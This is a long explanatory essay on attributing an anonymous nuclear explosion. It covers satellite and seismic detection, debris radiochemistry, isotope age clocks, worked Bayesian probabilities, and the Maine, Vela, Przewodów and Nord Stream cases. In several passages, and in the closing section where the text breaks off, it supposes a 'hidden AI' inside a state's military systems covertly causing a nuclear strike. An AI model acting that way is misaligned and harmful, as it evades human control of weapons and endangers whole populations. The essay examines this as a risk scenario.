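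Satellites may precisely locate a missile launch in the open sea, but the location doesn't identify the country responsible, since the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India all have submarines that carry ballistic missiles. Officials would also have the missile's acceleration, which may indicate its type, and whatever their navy knows about submarines in the area. This might be enough to name a suspect, though with less certainty than if the missile had come from a known silo. Kahn's imaginary nation that lost two cities to submarine missiles faced this problem with even less evidence.

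If a weapon is brought in covertly, there is no launch to detect. The warning system can then show only that no missile arrived, which is still useful to leaders who fear that a larger attack is under way. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) similarly distinguishes open attacks, which the United States deters through early warning and the threat of retaliation, from covert ones, which it must be able to attribute in order to deter. Dunlop and Smith (2006), in *Who Did It?*, expected debris to help identify those responsible, but conceded that it would give a less clear signature than a missile launch from an established country.

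### Flash, tremor and sound

A nuclear explosion gives off light, heat, an electromagnetic pulse and radiation, and sends pressure waves through the ground and the air. US GPS satellites carry sensors to detect such explosions, but these sensors cannot record how the nuclear reaction builds up from moment to moment. Weapon designers told the National Academies committee that this measurement was important for reconstructing a device. The committee thought taking it in more places might shorten the time needed to work out a weapon's design.

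The international network set up to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will have 321 stations when complete: 170 seismic stations, 60 for very low-pitched sound in the air, 11 for sound in the oceans and 80 for radioactive particles or gas (Chichester 2024, *Nuclear Forensics*). Seismic waves reach stations around the world in a few seconds to about ten minutes, but particles and gas travel only as fast as the wind carries them. Jay Tilden and Dallas Boyd, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, give an extreme example in *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* (The National Interest). When North Korea tested a weapon in February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded the explosion, but a station in Japan detected telltale xenon gas only eight weeks later. That test was underground, but an explosion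 in a city would release its debris at once.

Experts could estimate the explosive yield within hours. Dunlop and Smith mention using seismic readings, photographs of the crater and the distance at which windows survived the blast. There would be no doubt that an explosion had occurred in a city, but in a remote place even that can remain uncertain, as it has since an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash in 1979.

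By the end of the first day, leaders would therefore know when and where the weapon exploded, roughly how powerful it was, and whether others had gone off. Cary's argument from scale relies only on these facts. But weapons of the same yield produce much the same flash and tremor whoever built them, so these signals would do little to distinguish one suspect from another.

### What the debris adds

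Debris analysis began as a way to study foreign nuclear tests. In 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles a few days after the first Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test some weeks later. During the Cold War, analysts usually knew which country had set off an explosion and wanted to learn what kind of device it was. After an anonymous strike, they would have to use what they learned about the device to identify its owner.

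*Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, is the fullest public account of how investigators would collect and analyze the debris. Radiation would keep people away from the crater for some time, so ground teams would collect fallout downwind while aircraft sampled the drifting cloud. A few hundred nanograms of fission products, about a billionth of the total, is enough for the radiochemical analysis. But analysts need several samples, because some elements condense out of the fireball sooner than others and a single sample could be unrepresentative.

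In the laboratory, radiochemists separate the debris into groups of chemically similar elements and measure the gamma rays from each group. They use these measurements to identify radioactive isotopes, which are forms of an element that differ in their number of neutrons. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies and decays at its own rate, and chemists can identify it by either property. Atoms of fuel that did not split show what the bomb contained. Analysts can estimate the weapon's efficiency, and so its sophistication, by comparing the number of these atoms with the number that did split. Neutrons from the explosion also make nearby parts of the weapon radioactive, which gives clues to its other components.

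The 2008 working group estimated how long each answer would take:

| Question | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less |
| What was the yield? | Hours |
| Did the weapon use uranium or plutonium, and was it simple or sophisticated? | Hours to days |
| Which isotopes did the fuel contain? | Several days after samples reach a laboratory |
| How old was the material, and how did somebody produce it? | A week to months |
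| What was the design of the device? | Weeks to months |

These times assume that teams can reach the fallout and move samples quickly. The group warned that the work could take longer if people or equipment were not ready, and that political leaders would face uncertainty for "days to months".

Even the early findings would shorten the list of suspects. In 2008, seven countries had exploded plutonium weapons and another six had enough separated civilian plutonium to make one, while more than forty had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb. Signs of a thermonuclear reaction would make a homemade device very unlikely. But such findings would rule out terrorist groups and states without a weapons programme long before they ruled out a great-power rival.

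More staff and better machines could shorten some delays but not all. Debris contains isotopes that decay at different rates, and Dunlop and Smith explain that analysts need days before they can measure some of the longer-lived ones with certainty. To reconstruct the weapon's design, analysts feed early measurements into computer models, and the results may show that they need more measurements or even new samples. The American Physical Society and AAAS group expected some early findings to need revision, and feared that pressure to name a culprit could lead to a mistaken or opportunistic accusation.

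Dunlop and Smith thought the delay would be helpful because it would impose a "temporary moratorium" on catastrophic reactions, since leaders could legitimately tell the public that they must wait for the evidence. Tilden and Boyd, however, think that an analysis lasting weeks would take far longer than leaders would want to wait before responding, or than the public would expect them to. Either view can hold, depending on whether the victim's forces could survive an attack while its leaders wait.

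### Why a match needs reference samples

Plutonium forms when uranium in a reactor absorbs neutrons, and the longer the plutonium stays there, the more of it turns into heavier isotopes. The proportions of the isotopes are therefore clues to the type of reactor and how its operators ran it. In computer models, the American Physical Society and AAAS group could easily distinguish plutonium made in fast-breeder reactors, ordinary light-water power reactors and reactors fuelled with natural uranium.

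The models were much less able to distinguish between the natural-uranium reactors that most nuclear states built to make weapons material. They could identify a British type that North Korea later adopted. But plutonium from reactors like the American ones at Hanford, in Washington State, looked almost identical to plutonium from a Canadian-designed type that India and Pakistan used. Russia and China reportedly built near-copies of the Hanford reactors, so an American president who suspected either country might be unable to determine from reactor type whether the plutonium was Russian, Chinese or American.

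Uranium is generally less revealing. The presence of uranium-236 shows that the material has been through a reactor, which suggests that its owner also makes plutonium. Enrichment leaves only a faint isotopic trace, so analysts may be unable to tell which method a country used.

Radioactive decay also lets analysts estimate when somebody last purified the material. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 in 14.4 years. If the last purification removed all the americium, and R is the ratio of americium-241 to the plutonium-241 that remains, the age in years is

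age = 14.4 × log₂(1 + R),

ignoring the much slower decay of the americium. Equal amounts give an age of 14.4 years, and three times as much americium as plutonium-241 gives 28.8 years. Up to a dozen pairs of isotopes can serve as clocks of this kind, so analysts can check one against another. In American weapons plutonium, the americium clock often gives too great an age, apparently because some americium remained after the last purification. If the age showed that the material dated from before a country had any plutonium, that country could not have made it.

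Impurities can distinguish materials that isotopes cannot. Iron and chromium may come from steel tools, and particular alloys may suggest a particular producer. Chichester describes an exercise in which laboratories from nineteen countries and one multinational organisation examined two batches of uranium fuel pellets. The French atomic energy commission had made both from the same source materials, but by different physical processes. Isotopic measurements could not conclusively distinguish the batches, but impurities and physical structure could. An explosion destroys the physical structure, however, and the 2008 group expected analysts to rely largely on isotopes afterwards. A laboratory's success with seized material is therefore a poor predictor of its success with fallout.

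Because calculations may not identify the source, analysts need samples from the candidate stockpiles to compare with the debris. Each country ran its plants in its own way, so samples can differ in ways an outsider could not have predicted. An incomplete collection is still useful, since a mismatch can clear a suspect even when the true source is missing. But even if no sample matches the debris better than the rival's, a stockpile missing from the collection might.

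The countries with the most relevant material are also the most secretive about it. In 2008, Russia classified the isotopic composition of its weapons plutonium. Michael May, who chaired the working group, had proposed with two colleagues that governments store such data in a coded form that investigators could compare with debris without reading the rest. The group thought governments would have a good reason to take part, because taking part would make a false accusation less likely. An innocent rival might recognize this benefit after an explosion, but by then its accuser would have less reason to trust any samples it supplied.

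The victim may also control access to the debris. Dunlop and Smith imagined terrorists destroying part of Moscow in the hope that Russia would blame the United States. The narrow plume of fallout would probably drift east and take about a day to reach Kazakhstan, and until then the Russian government could keep foreigners away from it. They thought this secrecy would fail because Russian scientists would make their own measurements and foreign experts could sample the plume once it crossed the border. But during that first day, the United States would have little physical evidence of its own to answer a false accusation.

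### The American programme and international monitoring

American nuclear forensics has long relied on a small number of specialists. In 2008 the national laboratories had roughly 35 to 50 scientists in the field, and the working group estimated that an emergency would require two to three times as many. The programme improved substantially until the end of 2016, according to the National Academies. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency cut its funding in 2017 and 2018. The cuts came as the Trump administration shifted its attention from nuclear terrorism to competition with Russia and China, although an unclaimed explosion could be relevant to both.

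The National Academies committee reported in 2021 that results had become faster since 2010, partly because the Air Force centre that monitors nuclear explosions had identified tasks that laboratories could do in parallel. The committee removed some specifics from its public summary, so outsiders cannot simply update the 2008 timetable. It also judged the programme under-resourced in most areas and warned that its abilities would "atrophy" without consistent support. In an August 2019 exercise called Pathfinder, agencies had tested how they would share findings after an explosion, but limitations forced the organisers to reduce its scope. The committee wanted more realistic exercises, some held without notice, that involved real decision makers.

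The United States might need forensics not only for deterrence but also to prevent retaliation against the wrong country, including after an attack on an ally. The National Academies report warns that a wrong attribution could lead to war against the wrong party. The committee added that intelligence and police work, which it did not examine, may matter as much as forensics or more in determining who was responsible. Lieber and Press expected the same.

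A presidential memorandum of January 2021 reorganised the programme, with the NNSA in the leading role. Tilden and Boyd (2021) reported that government-wide spending on nuclear forensics was less than $100 million in 2019 and that the NNSA had since more than doubled its own share. For 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) requested money to keep emergency teams trained and equipped for advanced forensic assessments. The department's 2027 request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, lists faster attribution and new ways to establish where material came from among its priorities.

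That request seeks $2.39 billion for all nonproliferation programs, about 1 per cent more than Congress approved for 2026. The total also covers programs such as converting research reactors and removing uranium from other countries, so it is a poor guide to forensics funding. Some members of Congress have discussed proposed cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Losing staff would be a particular problem for forensics because its specialists take years to train.

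On 30 September, the NNSA (2026) set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions. Political conditions are less favorable for international monitoring. The United States and China have never ratified the test-ban treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. According to the Associated Press' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both countries deny.

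The monitoring stations can operate while the treaty is not in force, but on-site inspections cannot begin until it is. Stations also depend on the countries that host them. Tilden and Boyd point out that after a 2019 explosion, which American officials linked to a Russian nuclear-powered missile, four nearby radiation sensor sites went offline. A government that took stations offline could delay data that other countries needed to clear themselves, though it could not hide the destruction of a city.

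### Whose weapon and whose decision

Laboratory work can establish where a weapon or its material was made (provenance), but this does not by itself show who decided on the strike (authorship). If the weapon had been stolen from Russia, investigators could correctly trace it there, and a president could still wrongly conclude that the Russian government had ordered the attack. Better instruments could not correct this mistake, and might make the president more confident in it.

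| Whose weapon it was | Who decided to use it | What a correct match shows | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's | The rival's government | The rival's stockpile | Little danger of blaming the wrong party |
| The rival's | A thief, a rogue officer or a hidden AI | The rival's stockpile | The victim blames the rival's government |
| A third state's | That state's government | The third state's stockpile | The victim may already have hit the rival |
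| The victim's own | An insider or a hidden AI, or nobody, if it was an accident | The victim's own stockpile | Leaders may not consider it in time |

The last row, a match with the victim's own arsenal, is the easiest to forget. The National Academies included "Was it ours?" among the questions a president would ask after an explosion, but Tilden and Boyd doubt that leaders everywhere would stop to ask it. If an Indian or Pakistani weapon exploded by accident, they think the government might immediately conclude that its neighbour had attacked. They hope that rapid analysis could prevent retaliation, but the match would have to arrive before the leaders acted.

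If the weapon came from another country, Tilden and Boyd say the United States should immediately press that country's government. They describe the country as the likely point of origin, "if not the culprit", and expect the threat of retaliation to make its government reveal whether any more material was missing. An innocent government might have information that nobody else could provide. But it would see the demand as a threat from a country that had just lost a city, and it might put its own forces on alert before it knew whether any of its warheads were missing.

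Plutonium has the same isotopes whether a government supplied it or lost it, so investigators need intelligence, police work or the owner's records to tell which happened. They need the same kinds of evidence to determine whether a government or a hidden AI caused the launch. A missile's track can be followed back to a launch site, but it does not show who gave the command.

Officials would still have some reason to treat a match as evidence of the owner's guilt. The 2008 group thought outsiders were less likely to obtain an intact weapon than nuclear material, and noted that most weapons have security features that make them hard to use without special knowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary terrorist group was responsible, but a weaker reason to doubt that an insider was, including a hidden AI in the rival's own military systems.

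In the running example, officials had put the chance that the rival was responsible at 58 per cent, with 35 per cent for a third state or group and 7 per cent for an unsuspected attacker. Suppose the debris then matches the rival's stockpile. Officials put the chance of such a match at 95 per cent if the rival attacked and 5 per cent if a third state or group did. They put it at 50 per cent for an unsuspected attacker because they have little idea whose weapon that attacker would use.

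Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives about 0.554 for the rival, 0.017 for the third party and 0.035 for the unsuspected author, a total of 0.606. The rival's share is 0.554/0.606, or about 91 per cent. The table compares this with two other possible findings. One is a mismatch, with the remaining likelihoods of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.5. The other is a vaguer result, with invented likelihoods of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.5, in which the debris points only to a type of reactor that several countries have used.

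| Forensic finding | Rival | Third state or group | Unsuspected author |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| The debris matches the rival's stockpile | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| The debris shows only a shared reactor type | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| The debris does not match the rival's stockpile | 7% | 84% | 9% |

A mismatch does the most to prevent a mistaken war, cutting the probability that the rival is guilty from 58 to 7 per cent. Tilden and Boyd consider it somewhat fanciful that terrorists might use a nuclear weapon to set two nuclear powers against each other, but note that evidence clearing the innocent side would be especially valuable in that case. The rival can benefit only if the weapon came from somewhere else.

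A match nearly eliminates the third party but only lowers the probability of an unsuspected author from about 7 to 6 per cent. A guilty rival is 19 times as likely to produce a match as a guilty third party, but only 1.9 times as likely as a guilty unsuspected author. If officials thought a hidden AI would almost certainly use the rival's weapons, they should raise the chance that its strike would produce a match from 0.5 to 0.95. The match would then not help them distinguish the AI from the rival's government. The rival's probability would be 87 per cent, and the unsuspected author's would rise to 10 per cent.

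A leader who was 91 per cent sure of the rival's guilt but insisted on 95 per cent would need only one more piece of evidence, provided it was about 1.8 times as likely to turn up if the rival were guilty as if the rival were innocent. A suspicious movement of the rival's forces might qualify, even if the rival had moved them because it expected to be blamed.

Officials who assigned no probability to an unsuspected attacker would not need the extra evidence. Without that 7 per cent, they would start with a 63 per cent probability that the rival was guilty and a 37 per cent probability that the third party was, and the same match would raise the rival's figure to 97 per cent.

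## What happened after real events whose author was unclear

Governments have often had to respond to an explosion before they knew who had caused it, although never to a nuclear explosion in one of their cities. Four such events are well documented: the loss of the American battleship Maine in 1898, a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979, the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022, and a missile that killed two people in Poland seven weeks later. In three of these cases, people first blamed an established enemy, probably wrongly each time. Only the loss of the Maine led to war.

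### The Maine

In early 1898 Spain was fighting a rebellion in Cuba, and many Americans wanted their government to help the rebels. President William McKinley sent the Maine to Havana in January, after riots in the city. On 15 February the ship exploded in the harbour. RealClearHistory (2019) puts the death toll at 266, including the injured who died later.

Some newspapers blamed an attack almost at once. Five days after the explosion, a New York headline declared that only a mine could have blown up the ship, although a Los Angeles paper printed the opposite opinion the same day. Most experts now prefer the explanation of an internal explosion, which people also proposed from the start. According to the Spanish American War Website, it was favoured by the Spanish authorities in Havana, whom it would have cleared of blame, and by other foreign naval experts and some American observers.

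The navy convened a court of inquiry under Captain William Sampson, which sent divers to the wreck and heard witnesses. It reached its finding on 21 March after 23 days of work, according to McKinley's message to Congress, which the History News Network reproduces. The court decided that a mine under the ship had set off ammunition in the forward magazines. Its best evidence was a stretch of keel and bottom plating bent upwards into an inverted V. McKinley reported that the break was about thirty feet above its normal position, and the court thought that only a mine could have done this.

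In its report, which the Naval History and Heritage Command has published, the court also admitted that it had found no evidence "fixing the responsibility" on anyone. Many Americans accused Spain anyway. But Spain had little to gain from killing American sailors, because it would probably lose a war with the United States. The Cuban rebels were natural suspects, because they would gain a powerful ally if Americans blamed Spain. An attack by them would fit Kahn's second kind of catalytic war, in which a desperate party draws a stronger one into its fight, but nobody has shown that they were responsible.

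Spain proposed that impartial experts determine the cause of the explosion, and promised in advance to accept their verdict. On 11 April McKinley told Congress that he had not replied to this offer, and asked for authority to use the armed forces in Cuba. He argued that the explosion, whoever had caused it, proved that Spain could not keep a visiting warship safe in its own harbour. He thus held Spain responsible for failing to prevent an attack, much as the United States now threatens any state that "enables" nuclear terrorism. Weapons and Warfare recounts that Congress agreed on 19 April and that McKinley signed its resolution the next day, 64 days after the explosion. War followed within days.

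The sinking of the Maine was only one cause of the war. McKinley also cited the suffering in Cuba and the damage to American interests, and many members of Congress had wanted to intervene before the ship sank. The explosion made intervention much more popular.

Engineers drained the water around the wreck in 1911, and a second naval board again blamed a mine, though in a different place. A better explanation came in 1976, from a study commissioned by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme. It concluded that coal in a bunker had probably caught fire by itself and set off the magazine next to it, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*. Bunker fires were a known danger. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Analysis of the Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine* quotes a board that described fires on two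 other American warships, the New York and the Cincinnati, which had charred the woodwork in adjacent magazines.

In a passage that History Matters reproduces, Rickover doubted that an inquiry would have blamed a mine if the same damage had occurred in an American or friendly port. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a mine is three times as likely as an internal explosion to bend a keel into that shape. Someone who gave a mine a 50 per cent chance before seeing the wreck should then be 75 per cent sure of it. In a friendly port, where the starting figure might be 2 per cent, the same keel would raise it only to 6 per cent.

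Historians still disagree about what sank the Maine. One article from the Naval History and Heritage Command says the state of the wreck makes a mine "effectively impossible". Another of its articles, *Battleship Maine*, calls a definitive explanation elusive. It notes that some historians think the crew could hardly have missed a bunker fire, though they have little evidence for a mine.

This episode weakens the case for relying on delay to prevent a mistaken war. The earlier calculation in favour of waiting depended on the assumption that an investigation would find the truth. McKinley waited five weeks for a professional inquiry, but it reached the wrong conclusion, which probably made war more likely than if it had reached none.

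### The Vela flash

The United States used its Vela satellites to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which produce two flashes. The fireball first shines for about a thousandth of a second. Its shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the fireball. As this air cools, the light shines through again for much longer. On 22 September 1979, shortly before 1 a.m. Greenwich time, two optical sensors on Vela 6911 recorded this pattern.

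*Report on the 1979 Vela Incident* (Sublette, 2001) explains that the sensors did not take pictures and could not show where the light came from. Analysts later used underwater sound to place the source near South Africa's Prince Edward Island, in the southern Indian Ocean. Nobody had attacked anyone, so officials in Washington asked who might have tested a bomb. They suspected Israel and South Africa, which had prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert two years earlier, but both countries denied it.

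Experts soon disagreed about whether there had been an explosion at all. In October a panel of scientists sponsored by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, as Burr and Cohen (2016) report in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*. The White House convened another panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wright and De Geer (2017) describe a technical reason for this panel's doubt in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. During the second flash, the strengths of the two sensors' signals did not match as they should have if both were seeing one distant explosion. In mid-1980 the panel concluded that a small meteoroid had more probably hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

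The US Air Force sampled the air for over a month for fallout that could have settled the matter, but found no conclusive evidence, according to TheCollector's *The Vela Incident*. The meteoroid explanation did not persuade intelligence officials. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, cited underwater sounds typical of a nuclear explosion at sea. He called the panel's report a "whitewash" and blamed political considerations, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*.

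President Jimmy Carter's administration had reasons to prefer a meteoroid. It had just helped Israel and Egypt make peace, and a confirmed Israeli test would have put it under pressure to punish Israel. It also wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and critics of the treaty doubted that the United States could detect cheating. In February 1980, Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. These facts don't prove the panel wrong, and the mismatch between the sensors was real. But Ruina's panel found an accident while working for a government with little wish for a culprit, just as Sampson's court had found an attack in a country eager to accuse Spain. When physical evidence is ambiguous, the wishes of the government that commissions an inquiry may affect its findings.

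Later research favours a nuclear test. Wright and De Geer argue that, given the satellite's shape, most of the debris from a collision would have flown out of the sensors' view. They attribute the mismatch to the satellite's age and point out that its background readings were also abnormal in tests after the event. A companion article, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), adds evidence from underwater sound and from sheep. Laboratories had found iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in the thyroid glands of some Australian sheep, and De Geer and Wright think the animals could have grazed where the wind would have carried the fallout. The light, the sound and the iodine fit an explosion at roughly the same time and place, which would be an odd coincidence if a meteoroid had caused the flash.

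The dispute has lasted for decades partly because nobody can gather the evidence again. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so less than a thousandth of it remains after eighty. The American government also kept the underwater recordings secret, so outsiders had to rely on declassified letters and reports describing them.

No crisis followed because nobody needed an answer. The flash killed no one and damaged no country's territory, and neither suspect was an enemy of the United States, so officials could disagree for years without making anybody less safe. A government that had lost a city would have far less patience with disagreement among experts.

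### Przewodów

On 15 November 2022 Russia fired about a hundred missiles at Ukraine. That afternoon a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so a deliberate Russian strike could have brought Russia and the United States into direct conflict.

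Within hours, the Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called the incident a Russian attack on collective security. Russia's defence ministry denied responsibility and called the accusations a provocation. Around midnight, the Polish foreign ministry announced that the missile was Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador.

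The ministry's description fit a missile from either army. The weapon was apparently an S-300, a Soviet-designed missile that both Russia and Ukraine used. An official who knew only where the missile had been built could easily have blamed the wrong government. A match between nuclear debris and a rival's stockpile could lead to the same error.

Polish and American leaders responded cautiously. Poland raised the readiness of some military units and considered asking for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which commits the allies only to talk. President Joe Biden met allied leaders at a summit in Bali and said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. By the following afternoon Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had both said that Ukrainian air defence had probably fired it at an incoming Russian missile.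 The Associated Press withdrew its report.

They could correct the mistake within about a day because NATO was already monitoring the border closely with radars and surveillance aircraft, and Polish investigators had the crater and the fragments on their own territory. As far as is publicly known, direct contact with Moscow helped little. The heads of the CIA and Russia's foreign intelligence service had met in Ankara the day before to discuss the risks of nuclear use, but after the explosion the staff of America's top general, Mark Milley, tried and failed to reach his Russian counterpart.

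Zelenskyy kept insisting for a time that the missile was not Ukrainian. His government stood to benefit if the allies blamed Russia, though nothing suggests that Ukraine fired at Poland on purpose. The victim in a catalytic crisis may likewise get advice from friendly governments that would benefit if it blamed the wrong attacker. In this case the allies had their own data, so they did not need to rely on Kyiv's.

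If Russia had fired the missile, war would not necessarily have followed either. Leaders would still have had to decide whether the missile had gone astray and whether two deaths justified a military response. Poland's interest in consultations suggests it was considering a much milder response.

### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea tore open three of the four Nord Stream 1 and 2 pipes, which Russia had built to carry gas to Germany. Several Western countries at first blamed Russia, and Russia accused American and British intelligence, according to ABC News' *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage of Nord Stream* (2026). Babel's *German court keeps Ukrainian veteran Serhiy Kuznetsov in custody* reports that the United States, Britain and the European Union called the explosions deliberate sabotage.

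The early case against Russia was circumstantial. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, had cut off gas through Nord Stream 1 a few weeks before the explosions, and had a navy able to carry out the attack. But a Russian company, Gazprom, owned all of one pipeline and half of the other, and Moscow could stop the gas by closing a valve. Some officials also knew more than the public. The Washington Post reported in June 2023 that, three months before the explosions, a European intelligence service had told the CIA about a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines.

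German investigators gradually built a case against a group of Ukrainians. The fullest public account is *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) on whether to keep one suspect in custody. Seismic records and the damage to the pipes showed that somebody had attached explosives to the outside. Metal fragments carried traces of RDX and HMX, which are almost exclusively military explosives. In January 2023, nearly four months after the explosions, investigators found traces of both on the Andromeda, a sailing yacht that a group had chartered in September 2022. The charter company had not rented the yacht to anyone else since.

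Investigators identified a suspect through ordinary police work. A driver had taken people and diving equipment from the yacht back to Ukraine, and Polish border guards had recorded a passenger's passport. The passport was forged, but experts matched its photograph to the genuine passport of Serhii K., who had been an officer in a Ukrainian special forces unit. Lieber and Press trust this kind of evidence, but here it took years to bring a suspect to court.

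The BGH inferred from the crew's military explosives, forged identities on genuine documents, high level of skill and political aim that a foreign state had very probably ordered the attack. This inference is sensible as long as only states have such abilities and aims. The same reasoning would lead investigators to blame a state even if a sufficiently capable AI were responsible.

Serhii K. denies involvement. His lawyers also argued that the attack was obviously the act of a state and that he was therefore immune from prosecution. The court agreed that a state was probably behind it but held that immunity does not cover covert violence that violates another country's sovereignty.

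German prosecutors charged Serhii K. over the Nord Stream sabotage on 1 July 2026, and the next day they said that he and six accomplices had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Ukraine's prosecutor general denied Ukrainian involvement and proposed a joint investigation (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*). The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. Serhii K. is the first person to stand trial for the sabotage (*Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'*, 2026).

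The court decided on 27 October not to end the trial, according to ntv's *Nordstream-Prozess in Hamburg wird nicht eingestellt* (2026). By early December it had held almost a third of the planned hearings, which run until June 2027, and had set no date for a verdict, as Boikov and Kostina report in *Следствие подвели* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. A second suspect is fighting extradition from Croatia, and Poland has refused to hand over another, according to DW's *Germany: Nord Stream suspect cannot claim immunity* (2026). The German parliament's research service wrote that nobody had proved any of the competing theories (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2025). No court has yet convicted anyone.

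NATO sent more ships to patrol the Baltic and the North Sea, and promised a united response to deliberate attacks on its members' infrastructure. No government openly retaliated against Russia for the Nord Stream explosions. When suspicion moved to Ukraine, Germany continued to arm it and left the matter to the courts. A government can apparently tolerate an accusation against a partner when the same accusation against an enemy would have caused a crisis.

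The trial also shows why a victim may hesitate to show its evidence to a rival. The pipelines' operators, which Gazprom controls, are claiming €50,000 in damages from Serhii K., a small part of losses they put at more than half a billion. Their lawyers have already seen investigation files through this claim, according to *Nord-Stream-Vertreter erhielten Einblick in sensible Akten* (Stöber, 2026). Such files can include home addresses and passport details, and the defence says Serhii K. and his family are in danger. After a nuclear strike, a government that wanted to convince an accused rival might similarly have to expose informants and surveillance methods.

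### Why only one of them led to war

| | Maine | Vela flash | Przewodów | Nord Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 266 | None | 2 | None |
| First suspect | Spain | South Africa or Israel | Russia | Russia |
| Likelier explanation | Coal fire | Nuclear test, perhaps Israeli | Stray Ukrainian missile | Ukrainian team, according to German prosecutors |
| Time to that explanation | 78 years | Decades, and some still dispute it | About a day | Months for the first evidence, years for charges |
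| Wish for war | Strong in Congress and the press | None | Little | Little |
| Evidence available early | Divers and witnesses | One old satellite, underwater sound | Radar and fresh fragments | Seismic records |
| Contact between the rivals | Normal diplomacy | No rival involved | Intelligence chiefs had met, generals could not talk | Mostly public accusations |

The death toll fits the outcomes but cannot fully explain them. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people, about as many as died on the Maine. Investigators first suspected an Iranian-backed Palestinian group, then spent almost three years building a case before American and British prosecutors charged two Libyans. The United States sought sanctions against Libya but did not go to war over the bombing.

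Whether people already wanted war looks more important. Many Americans in 1898 wanted to fight Spain, and the court's finding gave them a popular reason. In 2022 Western leaders were supplying Ukraine but trying hard to avoid a direct war with Russia, so they had good reason to look for an innocent explanation for what happened in Przewodów. Russia's nuclear weapons presumably contributed to this caution, whereas Spain could not have destroyed an American city. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of fearing nuclear war from the effect of not wanting to fight.

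Better sensors shortened the period of mistaken blame, most clearly in Poland. They explain less about who went to war, because Nord Stream and Vela stayed unresolved for years without a military crisis. A fast answer matters when leaders are under pressure to act, as they were for one night in November 2022. Contact between the rivals explains even less. Washington and Madrid could talk throughout the spring of 1898, and Spain offered a neutral inquiry, but McKinley had no interest in one. Milley could not reach his counterpart in 2022, and no harm resulted. But a phone call would be most useful when a side has just lost a city or fears for its missile forces, and neither side was in that position that night.

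These cases support the claim that a rival would be blamed, since suspicion tended to fall on the established enemy. They offer much less support for the claim that fear would then make leaders strike before anyone could correct the mistake. None of these governments went to war before experts had reported, and in 1898 the experts themselves made the mistake.

A nuclear strike on a city would combine conditions that did not occur together in any of these four events. The public might be angrier than Americans were in 1898, while leaders would have sensors at least as good as those over Poland and an even stronger reason to avoid a wider war. Leaders might also fear another explosion within the hour, which no government had to consider over the Maine or Nord Stream. The first guess was wrong in three of the four events, but that fraction is not a general error rate. These events are famous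 partly because the first answer proved doubtful, and attacks by the obvious suspect rarely become historical puzzles.

In all four cases, somebody had also raised the likelier explanation early. Naval experts suggested an internal explosion within days, American officials soon thought of Israel and South Africa, NATO knew that Ukraine was firing air-defence missiles, and the CIA had heard of a Ukrainian plan. Investigators had to choose among existing explanations, which is easier than thinking of an author nobody had considered.

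## Whether a hidden AI would be suspected, and believed

In all four of those cases, somebody named the likelier culprit early on, but perhaps nobody would after a limited nuclear strike caused by a hidden AI. This section is about whether investigators would suspect an AI, and whether a frightened government would believe them if they did. How an AI could cause such a strike is a separate question.

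### Doubts about the premise

There is a good case that this could not happen. States with nuclear weapons keep the decision to use them in human hands. In its 2022 posture review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in 2024. Officers also check that an order is genuine before carrying it out. None of the AI incidents described below involved a weapon of any kind.

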